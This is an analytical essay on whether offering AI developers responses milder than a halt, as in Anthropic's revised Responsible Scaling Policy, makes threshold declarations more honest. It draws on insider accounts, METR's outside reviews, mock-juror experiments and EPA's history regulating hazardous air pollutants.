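Some testimony about Anthropic suggests that a gesture can relieve pressure. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argues that the company's early promises gave its staff "social license" to work there and got critics to leave them alone. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, complained that the company and its staff had used the promises to dismiss critics and to recruit people who cared about safety. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted that both had probably happened to some extent, in an exchange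 that thezvi reproduces.

But that gesture was a promise to halt. If Habryka is right, people relaxed because they believed Anthropic would stop when it had to. A framework with no intermediate responses would have reassured them at least as much. The episode supports the idea that people relax once a company appears to have taken responsibility, but it doesn't suggest that milder measures are especially reassuring.

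An intermediate response can also create pressure not to weaken it. When Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, it published a report explaining why it thought they were good enough. Karnofsky recalls that when colleagues later proposed changes to the safeguards, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the changes in the next update. This discouraged Anthropic from weakening the safeguards, but it did not make the company more likely to halt.

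### New normals and sunk costs

Painter's boiling frog image depends on people judging each step against the last one. A developer that has already restricted access and added monitoring may see the next, slightly more dangerous model as a small change from what it has already accepted. It might stop if it instead compared the new model with the one it sold two years earlier.

Escalating commitment could add to this. It is the tendency to put more into a course of action because of what one has already put in, even when it is going badly. One likely cause is the sunk cost effect, in which unrecoverable money or time still influences a decision. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, a preregistered replication with 821 online participants, supports marketing researcher Dilip Soman's earlier finding that the effect is weaker for time than for money.

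If that carries over to companies, an expensive security programme would make a developer more reluctant to give up its model than a delay would. The difference may be smaller in practice, because Soman also found that the effect for time grew stronger when people were helped to account for time as they would for money, and companies routinely account for staff hours this way.

Sunk costs may well explain why companies rarely stop, but they explain much less of why a company with more options would stop less often, as the off-ramp view holds. The largest sunk cost is usually the model itself, which the developer has paid for before it chooses any response, so this cost is the same even if halting is the only option. Money spent on safeguards is also easier to give up than money spent on training, because the developer can use the same security for its next model even if it halts this one.

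An intermediate response that becomes routine can also raise the standard. A developer that has built strong security for one model can protect the next at less extra cost. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, however, meeting the ASL-3 Security Standard also removed the grounds for a pause at that level. This was the intended effect, and it is harmless if the standard was high enough, but if the standard was too low, meeting it removed the only thing that would have forced the company to stop.

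Fixed thresholds are the obvious protection against gradual drift. Painter objected to losing them, but a framework can keep them and still offer several responses at each one. His warning therefore applies more to vague thresholds than to having many response options.

### Who decides whether the step was enough

The best evidence for the off-ramp argument concerns its last premise. thezvi writes that Anthropic relies on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic under the new policy, and that it was mostly doing so already by the time it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Engadget similarly interprets Painter's frog analogy as a warning that one rationalisation could follow another without end once safety becomes a grey area.

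Every other problem the argument describes is more dangerous when developers assess their own responses. An outside judge could tell a developer that its new monitoring was inadequate even if its staff felt they had done their duty. Without one, the people who chose the response also decide whether it worked, and they have reasons to hope it did.

But a developer under a halt-only framework also assesses itself when it decides whether its model has crossed the threshold. A company willing to overrate its safeguards would presumably also be willing to understate how dangerous its model is. Removing the intermediate responses would move the biased judgement to an earlier stage, where outsiders are less likely to see it. An external reviewer would help with or without intermediate responses.

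Having more response options does give the developer more chances to fool itself. When halting is the only option, the developer can fool itself only about whether the model crossed the threshold. Intermediate options let it answer that question honestly and still misjudge whether restricted access is enough, and then whether a month's delay is. By that point, though, it has at least admitted the danger.

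### The halts that may never have happened

The strongest objection to the off-ramp view is that there were hardly any halts for intermediate responses to displace. Several of Anthropic's harshest critics believe this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of stopping AI development, wrote that he could not recall an AI company keeping a promise to do something expensive for safety once "the bill comes due", apart from one partial exception at DeepMind. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable". thezvi, who quotes them both, thinks Anthropic broke important promises but gives it credit for admitting it would not have kept them.

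Karnofsky's view that no frontier company would have paused significantly because of such a policy is convenient for Anthropic, since it makes the change seem to have given up little. The view is more credible when people who wanted a pause share it. Thomas also says he had for some time thought a pause by one company alone relatively unlikely.

A prediction market seems to support the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence. Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would one day force it to pause. Habryka set up a market on the question, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%. By then Anthropic had dropped the commitments, so they could no longer force a pause, and the market doesn't show what the company would have done had it kept them.

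The objection is also stronger for long halts than for short ones. Karnofsky was writing about significant pauses, and a company that would never stop for two years might stop for two weeks to repair a security flaw. Short halts are the ones that restricted access or extra monitoring could plausibly replace, and the critics' pessimism about grand promises mostly doesn't apply to them.

A halt can be useful even if it never happens. If managers believe that they might have to stop, they have a reason to get the safeguards ready, which is the forcing function thezvi did not want to lose. One of Simonson's experiments also hints that an option can influence people who cannot choose it. Simonson and Tversky report that 43% of participants chose the longer-lasting of two calculator batteries, which was also more likely to corrode. When another group was also shown an out-of-stock battery that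 lasted even longer and was even more likely to corrode, 60% chose the longer-lasting of the original two. A halt that a developer would never carry out might likewise make a long delay look moderate. These are reasons to keep a halt in the framework, but they don't require removing the intermediate options.

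## The argument that cheaper responses make threshold declarations more honest

A developer decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold, and test results usually leave it room to decide either way. On the honest-declaration view, if declaring a crossing would be ruinous, the developer will tend to use that room to decide that its model is below the threshold. A less damaging response gives it less reason to do so.

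A team may look harder for flaws in a test that suggests danger than in one that suggests safety. Its overall finding will then be biased, even if nobody lies and the team could defend every individual judgement.

### How much room the tests leave

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included two thresholds that called for safeguards beyond ASL-3. A model would reach the first, CBRN-4, if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's working definition was a model that could make a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists roughly as capable as a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team, an ability that nobody can test in full.

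The second threshold, AI R&D-5, concerned a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic estimated that the effective computing power behind the best models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, multiplying 4.2 for larger training runs, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training. The threshold was two years of such growth in one year, or about 1,000-fold. But the factor of 3 was an informal estimate. If the true figure was 2, normal growth was about 24-fold a year, and two years' worth was only about 550-fold. Anthropic also counted projected growth, so whether the threshold was met could depend on a forecast.

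The lower thresholds turned out to be hard to judge too. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that the risk was high either. Even a large laboratory trial left the question open, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The same month, Anthropic admitted that ruling out AI R&D-4, a lower threshold for automated research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

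The burden of proof in version 2.2 made a declaration more likely in uncertain cases like these, but someone at the company still had to judge whether staff had met that burden.

### The pressure Karnofsky described

The main first-hand evidence that the burden of the required response distorts these findings comes from Holden Karnofsky's account, published when Anthropic replaced version 2.2. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and advised its Responsible Scaling Officer. A month after joining, he began pushing for the new policy, and he led the drafting. He therefore knew the old policy from the inside, but was also defending his own work.

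Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 within two years. Karnofsky thought that protecting the models against state-backed attackers by then would have required a pause, or restrictions with much the same effect, and that a threshold declaration would bring the public little benefit. Under those conditions, he felt enormous pressure to find that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. He also felt this pressure when the company judged whether its safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He did not think that Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

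He also thought the heavy burden of the required response had weakened the company's preparations. When Anthropic was working towards ASL-3, the goal of making its models hard to misuse for weapons was ambitious but achievable, and busy people in many departments cooperated to reach it. The ASL-4 goals were abstract and daunting. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security bit by bit and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon. This partly answers thezvi's worry about losing a forcing function, since the threat of a halt may not motivate people who see no way to avoid one.

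### The grey zone

Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can make neither a good case that the risk from its model is low nor a broadly convincing case that the risk is high. He expected Anthropic to spend a long time there.

The grey zone makes it easier for a biased developer to reach the conclusion it prefers, and it also makes declarations less useful. Anthropic had originally hoped that reaching an important threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. If the evidence is ambiguous, a company that halts gives up as much as it would if the evidence were clear, but may persuade nobody. Karnofsky thought that a pause in the political climate of early 2026 would look like crying wolf and would help competitors raise money and recruit. He didn't rule out that a pause might be the best way to sound the alarm in future, but he didn't want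 Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

His prediction that no frontier company would pause for long on its own is somewhat at odds with his account of the pressure. If he is right, a declaration wouldn't really have led to a long pause. Anthropic would more likely have retreated publicly from its promise, perhaps through the clause that let it lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them. That would have been embarrassing enough to create pressure, but it suggests that the consequence distorting Anthropic's judgement was less serious than halting for years.

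### What version 3 changed

Besides dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) split the company's old requirements into two lists. The first sets out what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second recommends what the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. The old requirement for security strong enough to stop state-level attackers is now one of the recommendations.

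Anthropic also promised two new kinds of document. The first is a Risk Report, published every three to six months, on what its models can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It also states whether the company thinks it has crossed a threshold and explains why the benefits justify the risks. The second, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out the public goals that thezvi doubted would push the company as hard.

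Making a response less disruptive is different from removing the consequence altogether. A developer that has to restrict access after a declaration, instead of halting, still has to do something, while one that only has to add a paragraph to a report can carry on as before. Version 3.0 mixed the two approaches, as the table shows.

| Threshold in version 3.0 | What version 2.2 required | What Anthropic now plans to do alone | Change |
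|---|---|---|---|
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Same safeguards, without the pause commitment |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Probably ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic never fully defined | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Cheaper response |
| AI in a position to carry out high-stakes sabotage | No exact equivalent; AI R&D-4 called for ASL-3 security and a case that misalignment risks were acceptable | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in its Risk Reports | Little beyond disclosure |
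| Automated research | At least ASL-4 security | Security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, better attacks on its own safeguards, externally reviewed reports | Cheaper response, mostly work already planned |

According to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments Anthropic made elsewhere, so the last row is less demanding than it looks. The company was working on much of the list before it declared the threshold met in November 2026. It had launched its security research projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October the company finished its new system for attacking its own biological weapons filters. A declaration therefore adds fairly little to the company's workload.

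It does have two other consequences. First, an outside reviewer must examine the private version of a Risk Report if it covers a model that meets the automated research threshold and Anthropic has removed details from the public version that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Second, Anthropic may have to delay development and deployment. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk or no longer has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise for when every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. Version 3.0 therefore kept the possibility of a halt but made it depend on what Anthropic believes about its rivals. Karnofsky expected these clauses, as written, to do little good or harm.

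The wording on pauses has since become slightly firmer. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. A developer could declare a threshold crossed, consider a pause and decide against it without contradicting that statement.

In the cost model, letting a developer declare a crossing without responding to it improves honesty as much as offering an intermediate response, but leaves more harm. A developer that declares and carries on unchanged avoids the penalty for silence and bears only *H*, the harm that it counts. When *H* is 50, its loss is 50 if it declares and 80 if it stays silent, so it declares. When *H* is 90, its loss is 90 if it declares and carries on and 100 if it halts, so a developer that would have halted declares and carries on. An intermediate response that removes 70% of the harm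 leads to the same two declarations but leaves harm of 15 and 27, not 50 and 90. A declaration with no response makes the public safer only if someone outside the company acts on it.

### Whether anyone would act on the news

Williams and Freund of GovAI argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have pushed governments and competitors to act together. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that admits unacceptably high risk and still justifies deployment. They also think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because doing so would have hurt its reputation more while the commitment was in place.

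Even so, they ended up more positive about the new policy than they had been at first. They compare three things Anthropic could have done. It could have kept its promise and paused, which in the company's view would have left it behind and unable to do useful safety research. It could have kept the promise and used its escape clause when the time came, but then it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and report more openly. They prefer the third because they think honesty about real constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

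They particularly valued that Risk Reports can cover models Anthropic uses only internally, since a model can be dangerous before the public has access to it. They knew of no other frontier developer that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain level. Neither would burden Anthropic much compared with a halt, so it could probably have added them without recreating much of the pressure Karnofsky described.

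Karnofsky and the GovAI researchers agree that Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused, but they make different predictions about how people would have reacted if it had. He thought a pause could easily discredit the company, whereas they thought it could spur action. If he is right, little was lost when Anthropic replaced a promised pause with a candid report. If they are right, the new policy makes honest declarations easier to make but also easier to ignore.

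### How far one insider's account goes

Karnofsky's testimony is one person's memory of how decisions felt at one company, and he published it to defend a policy he had led. Williams and Freund also describe the old policy's perverse incentive, but as part of Anthropic's justification for the change, so they don't independently confirm that the incentive affected anyone's judgement.

He is still worth taking seriously, partly because he is a senior employee making a claim that is somewhat embarrassing for Anthropic, that its risk assessments were under pressure to reach a convenient answer. His account also fits the company's earlier behaviour. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025 and later described their costs as reasonable. Under the same policy, it seems to have found it easier to act on doubt when the response was affordable. The comparison is loose, though,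 because its models may have been much further from CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 than from the lower thresholds.

His statement that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls is harder to fit into the argument. If it is true, the more severe consequence had not yet stopped Anthropic from making any declaration it should have made, and the milder one had nothing to correct. All of the benefit would come later, as models approached the thresholds and the pressure grew. If it is false, the old policy did more damage, but then Karnofsky failed to notice the bias or chose not to report it. Outsiders can't tell which, since they have never seen the full evidence behind each finding. A comparison of how often people made findings that carried a penalty, before and after the penalty changed, would be more convincing. Researchers have been able to do this in some areas of law and regulation.

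### What a cheap declaration is worth

If a developer loses nothing by declaring a threshold crossing, people might learn nothing from the declaration. In the earlier example with *H* at 90, the developer had to be 83% sure of a crossing to declare one on the halt-only menu, but only about 22% sure on the fuller one. People therefore learn much less about the danger from a declaration made on the fuller menu.

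However, the developer's silence becomes more informative. A silent developer might be 80% sure that its model is dangerous when the menu offers only a halt, but is less than about 22% sure when the menu is fuller. If a declaration has no consequence, the developer in the model declares whenever it sees any chance of a crossing, to avoid the penalty for silence. The declaration is then almost worthless by itself, and outsiders need to know how likely the developer thinks the danger is and why. In principle, Risk Reports give them this information.

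Anthropic's declaration of November 2026 shows how this can work. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced it through three versions of the company's share prospectus. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the automated research threshold. By 2 November it was warning that it might imminently meet the threshold, and on 10 November it said that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published a report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold.

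This is roughly what the honest-declaration view predicts. Under version 2.2, a comparable finding would have required at least ASL-4 security and, if Anthropic didn't have it, probably a pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic made its declaration early, based on a forecast, which is useful because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. The comparison isn't exact, since Anthropic had revised the threshold's definition twice since February. By July, the threshold required AI progress to reach twice both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI. Automation also had to plausibly account for much of the increase, and further acceleration had to seem likely.

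But the milder response is only one possible explanation. The models had also improved, and a company selling shares can face legal trouble if it hides something important from investors. Some investors may have welcomed the news. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, reads the first prospectus as presenting AI that improves itself as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and notes that the company expected to lose to rivals without it. Once a declaration no longer threatens a halt, a developer could have a commercial reason to exaggerate its model's abilities. A milder response would not correct this opposite bias.

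How Anthropic released the news also fits the GovAI researchers' concern about weak signals. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. It promised further reports, but at the time outsiders had Anthropic's conclusion without the forecasts behind it.

### Where the bias could go next

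A developer that no longer minds admitting that its model has crossed a threshold may still overrate its safeguards. Karnofsky felt pressure when judging safeguards as well as capabilities under Anthropic's old policy, so less demanding response options didn't create this bias. He thought Risk Reports would ease both kinds of pressure, because they only describe the level of risk and don't have to show that Anthropic has met a standard.

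Some of the pressure has probably moved to the exceptions. The possible delay at the automated research threshold depends on whether Anthropic has a significant lead, and the company has a clear interest in deciding that its rivals are close behind. It rarely knows for certain which models those rivals use internally. Outside review depends on whether Anthropic's redactions are significant, although the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that they are. Since version 3.2, the trust has also been able to request a review on its own initiative.

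The policy partly guards against another tempting argument, that Anthropic's models add little to the danger because competitors' models are just as risky. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. That requirement makes the argument harder to use, so the company may prefer to claim that the risk is low in absolute terms. The problem Karnofsky described at the old thresholds could then recur, though it should be milder because a board vote is at stake rather than a pause.

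Anthropic's report of August 2026 suggests that a developer's public account may not be fully reliable even when it has less to lose by declaring that it has crossed a threshold. According to Zinner, the company wrote that the leading signs pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, the level at which its threshold might apply. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in it. Anthropic's statement was accurate, but readers of the public version couldn't have known how close the factor was to 2, and METR thought that this version understated the acceleration. The pause commitment had been gone for six months by then, so something other than fear of a pause must explain the difference. Commercial secrecy could be the reason, since Anthropic said that it removed details to avoid helping other developers speed up.

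### Whether outside evaluators would be enough

If the problem is that developers judge themselves, an independent evaluator could decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The evaluator doesn't lose revenue when a model crosses one, so it might report honestly even if the developer kept a halt as the only response.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, provides some support for this. METR agreed that the company's models posed a low catastrophic risk as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. An outside group was therefore willing to publish a less convenient reading than the company's, although that reading didn't overturn the finding.

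Independent evaluators can still face ambiguous evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the confidential evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained very uncertain. An evaluator who is this unsure may hesitate to make a finding that stops a company's work, just as the courts in Andreoni's model convict less readily when the penalty is harsh. A milder response can therefore make evaluators more willing to make a finding despite their doubts, even though they don't share the developer's self-interest.

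Outside reviewers also depend on the developer for access. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Karnofsky described outside review as a high-stakes experiment for the company, because a reviewer gains the authority to criticise it using information that the company can't easily discuss in public. The stakes would be much higher if the reviewer's finding could force a halt. A developer that chooses its own reviewers would then have more reason to restrict what they see or to pick cautious ones.

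For this reason, responses milder than halting may work better when combined with outside evaluators. Anthropic has since announced plans, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to embed evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. It might have agreed to this under the old policy too, but nobody can check. A law that guaranteed evaluators access would weaken the case for milder responses, because the developer could no longer respond to a harsh consequence by keeping evaluators out.

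## What happened in law, regulation and public health when a middle option was added

An outside evaluator who hesitates to make a finding with drastic consequences is in much the same position as a juror. Psychologists can give two groups of mock jurors the same case but different sets of verdicts, a comparison nobody can make with AI developers. Governments have also changed the consequences of official findings. Those changes involved real stakes, but they are harder to interpret because other things usually changed at the same time.

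### Jurors with and without a middle verdict

After the 1967 Detroit riot, a jury trying a police officer for a killing at the Algiers Motel had to choose between first-degree murder and acquittal, and it acquitted him. The social psychologist Neil Vidmar then used a written case about a shooting to test how such a restriction affects verdicts. *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options* (Kaplan and Simon, 1972) reports that acquittals became more common as the mildest available conviction became more severe.

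In an experiment published in 1972, Vidmar divided 168 students into seven groups of 24 and gave each group a different set of verdicts to choose from. In the group that could choose only between first-degree murder and acquittal, 13 students acquitted and 11 convicted. In the group that could also choose second-degree murder or manslaughter, two acquitted, two convicted of first-degree murder, and the other 20 chose a verdict in between.

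This result can support both views of the menu. If any conviction stands for a threshold declaration and a first-degree murder conviction stands for a halt, the fuller menu doubled declarations from 11 to 22 but reduced halts from 11 to two. For halts to stay at 11, half of the 22 convictions would have had to be for first-degree murder, but only two were.

A middle option can reduce the number of severe verdicts without making verdicts less accurate. If the defendant was guilty of second-degree murder, everyone in the first group gave a wrong verdict, because the right one wasn't available. Similarly, a developer that can only halt or continue may have no right option when the danger is real but moderate.

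*Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making* (Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky, 1996) reports five experiments on legal choices, which found that people judged the same option more favourably when it was in the middle of the set than when it was at one end. This is the compromise effect from consumer research, in a setting where people are supposed to apply legal definitions. It suggests that some jurors choose a middle verdict partly because of its position. It also suggests that adding a harsher option could make halts more attractive. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had such an option, deleting a model's weights, and a temporary halt may look moderate beside that.

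It is unclear how far these experiments apply to AI. Vidmar's groups were small, the students decided alone, and their verdicts sent nobody to prison. More importantly, jurors lose nothing by convicting, whereas a developer would bear the consequence of its own finding. The developer therefore has more reason than a juror to avoid a finding whose consequence seems too severe, but also more reason to settle for a middle option once it has one. The experiments can't show which of these effects self-interest strengthens more.

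Juries also decide only once, so a juror who chooses manslaughter can't change the verdict to murder if new evidence comes in six months later. A developer that chooses a middle option can still halt later if new evidence comes in, and in the cost model this is the only way that adding options could lead to more halts. The jury experiments leave out that possibility, so they are a fair test of the immediate effect on halts but not of the long-term effect.

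### Eight hazardous pollutants in twenty years

Section 112 of the US Clean Air Act of 1970 resembled a framework in which a single finding forces a severe response. It required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list air pollutants that could cause death or serious illness, but let the agency judge which ones qualified. Once EPA listed a pollutant, it had 180 days to propose emission standards and another 180 to finalize them, and citizens could sue if it missed the deadlines. The standards had to protect public health "with an ample margin of safety".

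EPA assumed that no dose of a carcinogen was completely safe, so a strict reading of that phrase would have required it to ban emissions of any carcinogen it listed. *Chapter 7. Regulation of Hazardous Emissions* (Garrett and Winner, 1992) points out that this would have put many major industries out of business. A listing was also very hard to undo, because EPA would have had to show that the pollutant was "clearly" not hazardous.

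EPA listed eight pollutants between 1970 and 1990, including asbestos, mercury, benzene and arsenic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026). In 1977 the agency identified 37 pollutants, including benzene, as priorities for a decision. Many of the 37 were known to cause cancer in animals or workers.

*The Failure of Agency-Forcing* (Graham, 1985) describes how the consequences of listing a pollutant affected the way EPA handled evidence. In the early 1970s, the agency listed asbestos, beryllium and mercury after a fairly simple judgement that they were dangerous. Later, it wanted a comprehensive health assessment before listing a pollutant. Each assessment took a year or two to draft and another three to six months to pass a board of independent scientists. By June 1983, EPA had started assessments for 19 of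 the 37 priority pollutants, and the board had approved two in writing.

EPA could therefore avoid listing a chemical by continuing to study it, without ever concluding that it was safe. An AI developer can likewise avoid halting by continuing to order tests. Graham describes EPA's staff as reasonably well-intentioned people responding to a badly designed law. He notes that all five of the agency's administrators up to 1985 had implemented the section ineffectively, though they differed in party and in their commitment to the environment.

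*What Comes after Technology* (Mank 1994) quotes Walter Barber, an EPA official, who told Congress in 1981 that the agency had been reluctant to list chemicals without some assurance that they could cause harm and that controls could prevent it. The second condition is significant because a chemical can be hazardous whether or not anyone can control it. Similarly, Karnofsky felt the most pressure over thresholds that required safeguards Anthropic did not know how to build.

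But fear of the consequences was not the only cause. Garrett and Winner write that many observers thought toxic emissions mainly affected workers, whom another agency already protected. Public pressure grew only after 1989, when the government first published nationwide figures on releases. GAO's *Status of EPA's Efforts To Regulate Chemical Substances As Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors, cites policy changes within EPA and uncertainty about how much scientific evidence a listing needed as causes. An agency that expects to be sued will want more evidence, so the severity of the response may have caused some of that uncertainty, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

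### Mendeloff's thesis that strict rules lead to few rules

The policy analyst John Mendeloff argued in *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981) that American agencies regulated many toxic substances too little partly because they regulated a few too strictly. He used Section 112 as one example. He proposed issuing more standards and making each one less strict.

He argues that a very strict standard is expensive, and that the last part of the reduction usually costs the most. The agency therefore needs more evidence to defend the standard in court and to the White House, and industry has more reason to sue. Each rule then takes more staff time, leaving less for other hazards. He also argues that officials who expect a rule to be unreasonably strict may decide that no rule is better.

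Mendeloff compares an agency that issues one standard a year, cutting exposure by 95%, with one that issues five a year, each cutting exposure by 50%. If the hazards are equally serious and harm falls in proportion to exposure, the five milder standards prevent more than two and a half times as much harm as the strict one. They would probably also cost less per death avoided.

Mendeloff's thesis is close to the honest-declaration view, but it concerns regulators instead of developers. The reasoning is stronger than the evidence. His most direct example is the limit on workers' exposure to the chemical acrylonitrile that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted in 1977. The limit was less strict than the technology allowed, and it was the agency's only major health standard that industry hadn't challenged in court. But this is only one rule, and it was adopted when the president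 was especially worried about regulatory costs. Mendeloff also cites the view that EPA delayed its vinyl chloride standard for almost three years because it didn't want to defy the law or close the industry.

Mendeloff described his empirical case as much weaker than his conceptual one. He listed other reasons for the small number of standards, including the difficulty of starting a new agency and a shortage of good staff. He later developed the argument in a book, *The dilemma of toxic substance regulation* (1988).

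According to *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*, environmentalists, who were among those who most wanted strict regulation, fought for EPA to list many more dangerous chemicals and would accept standards based on the best available technology in exchange. They apparently thought that the law's severity kept chemicals off the list, and that this did more harm than the strict standards did good. Critics of Anthropic who doubted that it would ever pause could reason similarly.

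EPA was cautious about listing pollutants because it feared having to shut down industries, but it never imposed such a shutdown. When it regulated vinyl chloride in 1976, it rejected a ban and based its standard on available technology. In 1987 a federal appeals court confirmed that the law did not require zero exposure, but ruled that EPA had to decide what level of risk was acceptable without considering cost. If fear of shutdowns had been the only reason for EPA's caution, the ruling should have made new listings easier, yet EPA had added none by 1990. However, three years is a short time for an agency this slow, and Congress was already considering a complete rewrite of the law.

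### A cheaper finding that led nowhere

At the end of 1983, EPA promised Congress that it would decide within about two years whether to regulate 20 to 25 more chemicals. It then gave itself a middle option, the "notice of intent to list", in which it told the public that it thought a chemical probably needed regulating. A notice didn't count as a listing, so it didn't start the 180-day clock. An EPA manager told GAO that one advantage of the notice was gaining time.

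The law's definition of a hazardous pollutant stayed the same, so this case is a better test than most. EPA published its first notice of intent in June 1985, for chromium. By September it had published or promised three more, for carbon tetrachloride, chloroform and ethylene oxide. The agency had formally listed only eight pollutants in almost 15 years. It also announced that it would not regulate 11 other chemicals, so it became more willing to decide both for and against regulation.

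| Period | What followed when EPA found a pollutant hazardous | What EPA did |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 1984 | Binding deadlines for strict health-based standards | Listed eight pollutants |
| 1985 to 1990 | The same after a listing, but no deadline after a notice of intent | Published or promised four notices by September 1985; listed no more pollutants by 1990 |
| Since 1990 | Standards based on the best-controlled plants, with stricter ones later if needed | Added one pollutant to the 189 that Congress listed, and removed four |

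EPA expected to take two to four years to turn a notice into a formal listing and standards. But GAO counted eight listed pollutants in August 1985, and the Congressional Research Service counts the same eight up to 1990. None of the notices had therefore led to a listing when Congress took over. The easier finding made EPA more candid about chemicals it considered dangerous, but it did not make the severe response more common.

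The notices did not necessarily replace listings. EPA had been listing about one pollutant every two years and had avoided many of these decisions since the 1970s, so without the new option it might have kept studying the four chemicals. Congressional pressure also explains much of the activity in 1985, since EPA had a promise to keep. The notices set no deadline for the next step.

Acrylonitrile, the chemical in Mendeloff's example, is a clearer case of an off-ramp. EPA decided not to list the chemical, which Graham calls a known human carcinogen, and set up a pilot project with 15 states to see whether they could regulate the factories that emitted it. The milder response replaced both the finding and the severe response, which is the worst result on either view.

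### What changed in 1990

When Congress rewrote Section 112 in 1990, it raised the number of listed pollutants from eight to 189. It based the new standards on what the best-controlled plants already achieved and let EPA consider cost when going further. At first sight, these changes seem to strongly support Mendeloff.

But Congress wrote the list itself because it had lost patience with EPA, so the increase doesn't show whether EPA became more willing to find pollutants hazardous. If anything, EPA's own record since then suggests that it didn't. It has removed four pollutants and added only one, the solvent 1-bromopropane, in 2022. According to E&E News, a solvents industry group had asked for that listing in 2010. The law gives EPA 18 months to answer such a petition.

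EPA had fewer obvious candidates left after 1990, so one addition in more than three decades isn't directly comparable with eight in two decades. Still, the long delay over 1-bromopropane suggests that an agency can be very slow to make a finding even when an industry group is asking for it and the consequence is affordable.

The change produced much more regulation. By 1990 EPA had set standards for some sources of seven pollutants. It has since set them for more than 230 categories of source, such as refineries and steel mills. The milder standards probably helped, as Mendeloff would have predicted, but Congress also set strict deadlines, starting with at least 40 categories within two years. Nobody can say how many standards EPA would have issued if Congress had made them milder without adding the deadlines.

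Congress kept a version of the old health-based test as a second stage, which EPA would apply if the technology-based standards left too much risk. Mank thought this repeated the approach that had already failed. The more demanding response again fell behind. In *Air Toxics* (2002), the Congressional Research Service expected EPA to miss its deadlines for this stage and questioned whether the available data were good enough to carry it out.

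If a factory closed because of Section 112, its owners and workers lost far more than EPA, which didn't sell chemicals. EPA did face lawsuits and political blame, and these seem to have been enough to make it hesitate. An AI developer that would lose its own revenue should hesitate more. But a court could order EPA to regulate a pollutant once it was on the list, whereas a developer can often still rewrite its policy after declaring a threshold crossed. That makes the consequence the developer fears less certain, which should reduce the pressure to avoid a declaration.

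### A public health emergency with no level in between

International rules adopted in 2005 gave the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) a similar all-or-nothing choice, to declare a public health emergency of international concern or not. In January 2020 the committee advising on the new coronavirus was divided over whether to recommend a declaration, and it asked WHO to consider adding an intermediate level of alert. The director-general declared an emergency a week later, on 30 January.

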